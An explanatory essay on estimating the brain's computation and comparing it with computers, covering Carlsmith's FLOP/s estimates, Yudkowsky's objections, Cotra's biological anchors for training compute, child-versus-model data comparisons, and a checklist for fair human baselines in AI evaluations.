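Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms. A spike travels along a neuron's branches to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduced those signals for every relevant cell would therefore match the brain's performance, even if it left out most of the chemistry.

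The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per arrival to adjust the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per arrival to cover possible complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with a very simple model and about a million with a detailed model of the neuron's electrical behaviour, so 10¹¹ neurons again need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider the detailed model unnecessary. He thought learning would probably fit in the same range, partly because many of the changes it makes to synapses are slow. Adding the three amounts of computation together barely changes the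 estimate, because the range already spans a factor of ten thousand.

Brains also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift between cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may process information too. They are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the estimate if each needed as much computation as a neuron. Carlsmith cites research suggesting that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which he takes as a sign that neurons do most of the signalling.

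The functional method, which copies Moravec's approach, starts with a task that computers can already do and scales up from the part of the brain that does it to the whole brain. An image-recognition model that Carlsmith used needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, full human accuracy would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task would use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith called his estimates of these inputs "very made-up".

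The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer doing it could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. But the brain doesn't necessarily compute in steps like FLOP, and in theory a system can compute with very few erasures. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this, but did not treat the limit as proof.

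The communication method compares how brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, roughly estimated that the brain was no better at this than a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts counted each spike reaching a synapse as one step through a network, then multiplied the brain's steps per second by the ratio of FLOP/s to steps per second in eight supercomputers. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

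Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These figures are for running a finished system. The 2020 biological anchors forecast used his work as an input when estimating the computation needed to train one. A better design might need far less, as with the bricks in his bridge example.

### Choosing the level of detail

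The mechanistic range depends on spikes and synapses being the right things to count. Carlsmith found that most earlier estimates of this type fell between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Their agreement is weak evidence because they multiplied the same few quantities, so an error in that approach would affect all of them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a brain varied greatly with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracked individual molecules.

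Carlsmith applied the same kind of counting to a V100. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The true figure is about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's requirements for the same reason, particularly if large groups of unreliable neurons all represent one quantity.

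The estimate could also be too low. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Researchers trained an AI model to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, and scaling its compute up to the whole brain gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found that some of the experts he spoke to accepted a simple model until evidence showed that it left out something important, while others assumed that the brain's full complexity mattered until someone showed that it didn't. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this by experiment, because they can't record all of a living neuron's inputs along with its output.

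### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky argues that even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would not help predict when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He says they also use computation very differently, so matching the brain's operations is no better a guide than matching its watts. He thinks comparing operations seems more reasonable only because people know how brains and chips use energy but don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will.

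On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. The requirement falls as researchers learn more, and biology gives no information about how quickly.

One reason to expect brains and computers to use operations differently is that brains perform many slow operations at once. A computer that performs 1,000 steps a second, one after another, can imitate 1,000 units that each take one step a second at the same time. Those units often can't imitate the computer, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, the brain must complete a quick act of perception in at most 100 successive steps. Yudkowsky imagines running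 a spreadsheet on a computer with a clock speed of 100 cycles a second. It might need a billion processors to look up enough stored answers in time, although the arithmetic in a spreadsheet takes little computation.

Precision creates a similar imbalance. Transistors give exact results, so a chip can easily imitate a noisy process by adding random errors. Neurons are noisy, and a network of them would need many synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly. In both cases, a brain may need many operations for something a computer could do with few.

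The imbalance can also favour the brain. Some analogue circuits add two quantities by letting two electric currents flow into one wire, while a digital chip needs many transistors to do the same sum. Carlsmith notes that the brain may use physical shortcuts of this kind, which would be easy for living tissue but take a lot of computation to simulate.

The 20-watt objection is convincing against a forecast that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain. It is weaker against Carlsmith's conclusion, because he gave a reason why a certain number of operations would be enough. A program that reproduced the signals of every relevant neuron should do what the brain does, and he estimated how many operations running it would take. Nobody has a comparable argument that 20 watts would be enough. If brains also waste operations, as Yudkowsky expects, then the true requirement is lower and Carlsmith's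 figure is still enough.

### Whether the figure works as a rough bound

A forecaster could accept all this and still use the brain to set a broad range. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that AGI would be unlikely if the best supercomputers performed only 10⁷ operations per second, and that it would be surprising not to have AGI if they performed 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky answers that a range this wide could contain the right value by luck. He also denies that forecasters can use the human brain to decide where to centre the range.

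Computers have since passed Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second, and none of the machines described here immediately brought human-level AI. This is a partial test of his figure. Yudkowsky dates the first supercomputers of that speed to 2008 and credits Moravec with nearly getting the hardware right. Moravec himself dates them earlier. Several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached it for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. In 2020 a single V100 was ten times faster than Moravec's 1988 figure, and the Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was 40,000 times faster.

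This record counts against using the figure to set a date, but it can't show whether 10¹³ operations per second would be enough with the right software, because nobody had that software. However fast computers become, advocates of a brain-based bound can always say that the right software is still missing, so the bound is hard to refute.

Small nervous systems provide a better test, because hardware stopped limiting simulations of them long ago. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range, simulating all of them would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A V100 can perform more than 300,000 times that. Yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still didn't know enough about what each neuron does.

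The worm example supports Yudkowsky's view that missing knowledge can hold a project back long after the hardware is ready. The brain figure still has a modest use. Once ordinary machines are far faster than most estimates for the brain, a forecaster has little reason to treat a lack of raw speed as the main obstacle to running AGI. The figure is a poor lower limit, because a design unlike the brain might need much less computing power.

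### Natural and engineered efficiency

How much less depends partly on how well evolution optimizes. Yudkowsky thinks it had too little time to make general intelligence efficient. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel molecule used by cells, may waste almost no energy, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old, and human intelligence is far more recent. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes before they can spike again.

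Carlsmith adds that evolution worked under constraints engineers can avoid. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on food and grow from instructions in the genome, and evolution can't discard a design and start again. These constraints are reasons to think a better design is possible, but they don't show that engineers have one. Chips are also far from the physical limit. A V100 draws about 300 watts and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Landauer's principle would allow about 10²³ FLOP/s on the same power, a billion times more.

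Biology processes some kinds of information very efficiently. Carlsmith cites a study which found that cells building proteins from genetic instructions use several orders of magnitude less energy per operation than the best supercomputers. Christiano expected the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to the best possible as well, and to occupy most of its resources. If he is right, the brain figure is close to the minimum for those tasks. There is no general rate for converting natural efficiency into engineered efficiency, so a forecaster needs evidence about the particular function.

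The brain's often-cited energy advantage over computers depends on how many FLOP/s are needed to match it. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, a tenth of a V100 chip could do it on about 30 watts, or 1.5 times the brain's power. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would take ten V100s and 3,000 watts, or 150 times the brain's power. At 10¹⁷, it would take 1,000 V100s and 15,000 times the brain's power. All three FLOP/s figures are within Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Newer chips perform more FLOP/s per watt than the V100.

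### Counting the energy of learning

Those figures cover only the energy a brain or a computer uses while it is working. They leave out the energy a person uses over years of growing up and the energy developers use to train a model. An invented example shows how much including these can change the result.

Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a market summary, and an AI model produces one of equal quality in ten seconds on a single chip. The analyst's body uses 100 watts, and the chip and its cooling use 1,000. Over 20 years of growing up, the analyst's body used 6.3 × 10¹⁰ joules. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, that adds about 790,000 joules to each hour. Training the model took 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10¹⁴ joules. The training energy per summary depends on how many summaries the model writes.

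| What counts | Summaries by the model | Analyst, joules each | Model, joules each | Uses less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | Any number | 360,000 | 10,000 | Model, 36 times |
| Writing and training, but not upbringing | 100 million | 360,000 | 1,010,000 | Analyst, 2.8 times |
| Writing, training and upbringing | 100 million | 1,150,000 | 1,010,000 | Model, 1.1 times |
| Writing, training and upbringing | 10 million | 1,150,000 | 10,010,000 | Analyst, 8.7 times |
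| Writing, training and upbringing | 1 billion | 1,150,000 | 110,000 | Model, 10 times |

The second row favours the analyst because it counts the energy used for learning only for the model. If learning is counted for both, the result depends on how many tasks that learning is used for. A trained model can be copied, so developers can spread the energy of one training run over any number of tasks, but each new analyst has to grow up separately.

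Which row to use depends on the decision. For a manager choosing whether an analyst or a model writes the next summary, the upbringing and the training have already happened, so only the energy used to write it matters. A company deciding whether to train another model should count all of the training energy, because it can still avoid using it. It can't count the analyst's upbringing as a saving, since people will go on raising children whether or not the company trains the model.

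## Comparing machine training with evolution and childhood

The analyst in the last example spent 20 years growing up, but the ability to learn from those years came from evolution. A forecaster estimating how much computation it takes to train an advanced AI model can therefore compare training with either childhood or evolution. By the usual estimates, evolution took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as a childhood. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain's speed spans only a factor of 10⁴, so the choice between childhood and evolution affects the forecast far more than the uncertainty within that range.

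### The computation in a lifetime

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated both totals for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. (TAI is transformative AI.) For the lifetime total, she assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a person takes about 32 years (10⁹ seconds) from birth to reach peak productivity at work.

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

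The total depends much more on the brain's assumed speed than on the length of childhood. Stopping at 18 would cut it by less than half, while Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives lifetime totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough for transformative AI, even if childhood is the right comparison. Models in 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, was trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies also seem to start with expectations about faces, language and solid objects that a model has to learn or researchers have to build in.

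Cotra also raised the figure because she expected a transformative model to use about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. A larger model needs more computation for each example and also more examples, so making it ten times larger multiplies the computation needed for training by about a hundred. Her last reason came from Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and training a model is more like making something than running it. She multiplied the lifetime total by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", which gives 10²⁷ FLOP.

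A further adjustment raised this to 10²⁸. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it and made a fortune. She therefore cut every value below 10²³ from her probability distribution and gave less weight to values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. These changes removed about 30% of the probability, all from the low end, which raised the median.

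Training runs have since exceeded the raw lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs up to 2025 at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds even the lifetime total for a brain running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This is strong evidence against the simple forecast that AI will transform the world once a training run uses as much computation as a childhood. It doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to learn what an adult knows, because a better learning method might need no more computation than a child uses. It also doesn't test Cotra's adjusted figures. At the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues report, training computation takes about 17 months to grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and nearly three years to grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

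### The computation in evolution

For the comparison with evolution, Cotra estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. She multiplied the number of animals alive at any one time by the rate at which each one's nervous system computes and by the length of that period.

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a small worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm. The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶.

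Nematodes can stand in for humanity's ancestors because tiny animals have probably been about as numerous as they are now throughout the 600 million years. Seven billion people with brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but humans were rare until recently and absent for almost all of that period. Cotra said she hadn't investigated these inputs very thoroughly.

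Some accounts instead give 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution. That number comes from a different calculation by Ege Erdil, who used Landauer's principle to convert the energy the Earth received from the sun into computation. Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of such estimates, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the physical minimum energy per operation with the energy a human body uses per operation and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Changing the conversion rule alone lowers the estimate by a factor of 50,000, and neither calculation measures the computation nervous systems performed.

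Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how many neurons are alive at a time. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then added a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would require a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Cotra's figure is a total rather than a speed, so the comparable range is these speeds multiplied by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's figure falls inside this range, which is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

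### Blind search and the missing environment

The main reason to think 10⁴¹ is too high is that evolution searched blindly. A mutation changes an animal at random, and natural selection acts only on how many offspring the animal leaves. In machine training, a program calculates each adjustment from the model's errors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the writer Scott Alexander paraphrases a related argument by Yudkowsky. It places training somewhere between evolution, where chance eventually finds something good, and childhood, where an intelligent learner extracts as much as it can from experience. Yudkowsky expects new methods to move training towards the childhood end. This is a reason to lower the evolutionary total, but it doesn't show by how much, and the two ends are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

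Shulman and Bostrom list other ways that evolution was inefficient at producing intelligence. Much of its selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. A cleverer animal might also need more food or mature more slowly, and learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be eaten. Engineers running an artificial version of evolution could avoid these problems, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The largest reduction can't be combined with Cotra's total, because that would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single V100 chip can perform in less than two minutes.

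Cotra agreed that engineers could probably improve on evolution. Animal populations, for example, are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than an efficient search needs. She still centred her estimate on 10⁴¹, partly to make up for things she might have left out, such as the evolution of neurons' forerunners before 600 million years ago. For ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

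The calculation also leaves out the animals' environment. Neurons respond to what an animal sees, touches and fights with, so a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate those things too. Nuño Sempere, who raised this objection, estimated that this would add from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. Either amount is negligible beside 10⁴¹. But they also list an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the Earth molecule by molecule.

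| Change to the evolutionary calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| No change | 10⁴¹ |
| Add Sempere's range for the environment | 10⁴¹ |
| Spend as much on the environment as on the neurons | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simulate the Earth's molecules | 10⁶⁰ |
| Search 10⁵ times as efficiently as evolution | 10³⁶ |
| Search 10¹⁰ times as efficiently as evolution | 10³¹ |

The compute in the third row is enough for a fairly rich world. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre, so a plot ten metres by ten would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, enough to run a detailed video game. Divided among the worms, it comes to only about 10,000 FLOP/s each. That may or may not be enough, depending on how realistic the worms' surroundings had to be for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence, and they suggest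 an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning. If they are right, including the missing environment would add little to the compute needed. The molecular estimate would matter only if intelligence depended on molecular detail, and nobody has given a strong reason to think it does.

### The observer selection effect

If intelligent life were so hard to evolve that it arose on only one in a million planets with animals, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded on every such planet. This is an observer selection effect, in which the evidence people can see is limited by the conditions needed for anyone to see it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans would find themselves on a planet where intelligent life had evolved even if the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

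The effect matters because 10⁴¹ FLOP is the cost of one attempt, and that attempt is known to have worked. If the chance of success is *p*, a project that reruns evolution until it succeeds should expect to need 1/*p* attempts, so its expected cost is

10⁴¹ / *p* FLOP

The total rises to 10⁴² if *p* is one in ten, and to 10⁴⁷ if *p* is one in a million. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil adjusted for this effect by up to six orders of magnitude, equivalent to odds of one in a million. The formula sets no upper limit on the total, and at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rerunning evolution would be hopeless.

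Other animals provide some evidence about *p*. Octopuses and crows can both solve new problems, although their last common ancestor was probably something like a flatworm. If two separate lines developed this ability, getting there from a flatworm probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Luck could still have been necessary earlier, in producing an ancestor with the right kind of nervous system, or later, in getting from an ape's intelligence to a human's. People can't judge how likely these steps were by looking at other planets where they failed to happen.

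How much to worry about this also depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should reason that their own existence is more likely in a universe with more observers. Easy evolution would produce more observers, so a person's existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if they were a random member of the observers who actually exist, which doesn't favor easy evolution in this way. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to the self-indication assumption because it supports easy evolution with almost no reference to biology. Under the alternatives, they found that the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways it could be hard. They concluded that human evolution should still make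 people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

The lifetime total doesn't have this problem. Billions of children have learned to speak and reason, and we can also observe those who don't, so we don't have to infer the success rate from a single case.

### Words heard and words read

Data can be compared more directly than FLOP between a child and a model, because researchers can count the words each receives. Michael Frank, a psychologist, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that large language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. If a child hears 100 million words while growing up, a model would receive one trillion to ten trillion. GPT-3 was trained on less than that, 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra calculated that a person would need about 3,000 years to read that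 much.

A child learns from ten thousand times less data than GPT-3 did, but the two learn different things. GPT-3's training text covered law, chemistry and the plots of obscure films, and no child learns all of that. GPT-3 could also do far less with this material than a person could.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for researchers, limits entrants to a child's supply of words, 100 million or fewer. The best entries in 2023 scored higher on the challenge's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. A model can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child gets, although the tests cover much less than a child can do with language. In 2024, the organisers also found that entries which used more computation in training tended to score higher. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of words by processing the same words more thoroughly, so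 matching a child's data doesn't mean matching a child's computation.

Comparisons of game playing show similar gaps. Professional players usually train for a few years to reach the top level, while AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft and OpenAI Five needed the equivalent of 7,000 years of Dota 2. But professionals could already see, plan and recognise a soldier before their first game, and the few years of training don't include the evolution and childhood that gave them those abilities.

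### Counting the genome and the senses

Frank suggested that children may need fewer words because they start with some understanding of the world, learn through several senses and talk with people who respond to them. Including any of these factors would change the comparison, and researchers disagree about how much each one contributes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animal behaviour comes mostly from the genome and much less from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brain connections that let them learn very quickly. On this view, a child's few years of experience are the last stage of a much longer process, and a forecaster who counts only those years leaves out most of that process.

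The genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, however, so it has to pass on general rules for wiring one. It contains about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the space. Zador called this limit a "genomic bottleneck". But even a short message can be hard to find, just as a thief guessing a ten-digit lock combination may need ten billion tries. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that evolution deserves little weight because it contributed so little information.

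Cotra used the genome to make a separate estimate of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. It assumes a model that runs at roughly the speed of a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Each training example covers years of experience, about as long as a generation. She checked this reasoning against a smaller problem, training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. Mice have genomes about the same size as ours. If training only had to find a mouse-sized genome, it should have cost about $2 million in 2020, compared with $200 million for an ordinary neural network. Nobody had managed it by then, which she counted as evidence against the genome estimate.

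Counting sensory input can reverse the data comparison, so that the child needs more data than the model. At Moravec's rate of about 10⁷ signals a second from each retina, two eyes open for 16 hours a day would send nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ signals to the brain by the age of 18. That is about 25,000 times the number of tokens GPT-3 read in training.

But a signal from the eye is less informative than a word, because most of what a child sees is nearly the same as the moment before, while a sentence usually adds something new. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so learning language can't require all that visual data. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence that pictures don't help, because researchers may not yet know how to use them well. Forecasters have more reason to count visual data when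 they are predicting progress in robotics than in grammar.

### What evolution corresponds to

All of these totals assume that training a model corresponds to something in biology. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes challenged the usual choice, evolution, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Evolution produced a learning system that each person uses to learn. Similarly, AI researchers write the code for a learning system, which then learns during training. Byrnes therefore compared the genome to the code, childhood to training, and evolution to the researchers' search for code that works.

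If Byrnes is right, 10⁴¹ FLOP is almost no guide to how much compute a training run needs. It measures how much blind search evolution took to find a good learning system, whereas researchers search by reading papers, reasoning and running experiments. Their progress depends on ideas, which aren't measured in FLOP. Forecasters estimating training compute would then naturally start from the lifetime total and adjust for how much worse the researchers' code is than the brain's learning system.

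Cotra thought it unlikely that researchers would soon design by hand a method that learns as efficiently as a human, because they had used the same basic training method for decades and it still needed far more examples than a person does. Instead, she expected training to produce a model that has its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. In that case, training corresponds to evolution, and what the model learns afterwards corresponds to childhood. GPT-3 was already a limited example in 2020, since it could learn some simple tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

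Both comparisons can be partly right. When a language model is trained on text, it picks up facts, as a child does at school, and also becomes better at learning from new instructions, an ability that people owe partly to evolution. If most of the training goes into facts, language and skills, a multiple of the lifetime total is the better guide. Training could take much more computation if most of it goes into learning how to learn, because each trial may have to last long enough to show whether the model learns well. For example, a search that gave each of a million candidates a full lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still far below Cotra's total for evolution.

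Few people expect anyone to rerun evolution in full. Karnofsky writes on his blog Cold Takes that Cotra's method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks is unlikely. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and draw more attention to the field. Evolution's total computation is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction of how much compute a training run will need. That ceiling holds only if simulating the environment takes little compute and intelligence didn't evolve on Earth through unusual luck.

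## Testing people and AI systems on the same task

Evolution and childhood are hard to compare with machine training because researchers disagree about which parts correspond. Giving people and an AI system the same test avoids that problem. Both get a score in the same unit, such as the share of questions answered correctly, and researchers call the people's score the human baseline. But if people and the system take the test under very different conditions, the gap between their scores partly reflects those conditions.

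### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does when tested (its performance). Babies, for example, drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. But when psychologists put on puppet shows for babies, the babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently knew about gravity but lacked the hand control to show it.

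Firestone thinks researchers often overlook this distinction when they test machines. For example, some image-recognition programs confidently labelled a pattern of bars and swirls that people find meaningless a "crossword puzzle". The programs couldn't answer that it was meaningless, because they had to pick from a fixed list of labels such as "bagel", "starfish" and "school bus". When Zhou and Firestone restricted people's answers in the same way, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Some of the apparent difference in vision had therefore come from the restriction on answers. The programs may still see the pattern differently from people, since the two can agree more often than chance and still disagree often.

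Another apparent difference between people and programs disappeared when researchers chose the test pictures differently. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. In an early experiment, the accuracy of image-recognition programs declined gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects in a different way. But the experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) chose patches by testing a program, and its accuracy then dropped just as sharply.

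Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks had the same two answer choices as people, and poor eyesight couldn't explain why people scored better. Firestone therefore considered the difference real, at least for networks of that kind.

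### Comparing machines with an idealised person

Researchers can also score nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability, a mistake the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. This picture comes from introspection and common sense, which make human thought seem always rational and independent of its surroundings. Some psychologists, for instance, compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through a sheet of Plexiglas. If the children did better, the comfort of the lap might have been part of the reason.

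Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that AI needs far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, though people might intuitively count this as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner concludes that the ten minutes could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

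That count is generous, since successive views differ so little, and it still doesn't close every gap. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games in training, while Lee could have played at most 50,000. Each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000 to make up the difference. Buckner's argument is stronger against claims that people learn from a single example. Adults can copy an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, but only after years of practice with other characters.

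### When a machine's score means less than a person's

The opposite error is to assume that a machine that matches a person's score also has the person's other abilities. Employers trust exams because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law has usually spent years reading cases, and can probably also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing. An AI system may have learned to answer the questions without acquiring those other skills. Firestone mentions a program that defeated champion quiz players but also placed Toronto in the United States.

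Hans Moravec described a general pattern of this kind, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children*. Computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but they couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution had improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how much work they involve. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, and they wrongly assume the task itself is hard.

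Moravec's paradox is a reason not to rank tasks by how hard people find them and expect machines to master them in that order. But it is a weak guide to which tasks will be hard for machines next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it credits with solving an old open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. Much of this weakness, which looked like another case of the paradox, came from the way the test handled the model's memory, and OpenAI's next major model nearly reached the maximum score within two months.

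### Matching the conditions

Many published human baselines leave out information readers need to judge them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that a well-known claim that a program classified images better than people relied on a single human annotator. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods lacked the rigor and documentation needed to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

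Someone designing or judging a comparison can check these conditions on both sides:

1. Who the people are. Report how many took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether the baseline is their average, their median or their best score. *VISTA* (2026) compares an AI system with people on three benchmarks. One uses members of the public who had never seen the game, another the median of people recruited online, and the third the accuracy of 16 adults who all had degrees. "Human level" refers to a different group each time.
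2. Their training. A novice and an expert answer different forecasting questions. Cowley and colleagues advise against testing members of the research team, who already have ideas about how to do the task.
3. Pay and time. People who earn a fixed fee may give up early on hard items, and tired people make mistakes. A model doesn't tire, so a long test favours it unless endurance is what the researchers want to measure.
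4. Tools. If the model can run code or search the web, either let people do so or describe the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.
5. Attempts. A model's best result out of ten should be set against people's best out of ten.
6. Instructions. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 people played puzzle games while saying their thoughts aloud, and their instructions stressed talking in detail over finishing quickly. Their records are useful for studying how people reason, but their speed would make a poor baseline for a model with no such instruction.
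7. Prior exposure. Check whether either side has seen the items, or close copies of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes giving Google's Gemini 3 puzzles made of numbered cells. The model correctly referred to the colours those numbers stand for in an earlier ARC test, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. It had probably met similar puzzles in training.
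8. Cost. Report what each side cost per attempt and per success, since a model that costs more than the people it matches may not replace them.
9. Failure. State what happens to attempts that someone abandons, that run out of time, or that reach the right result by cheating.

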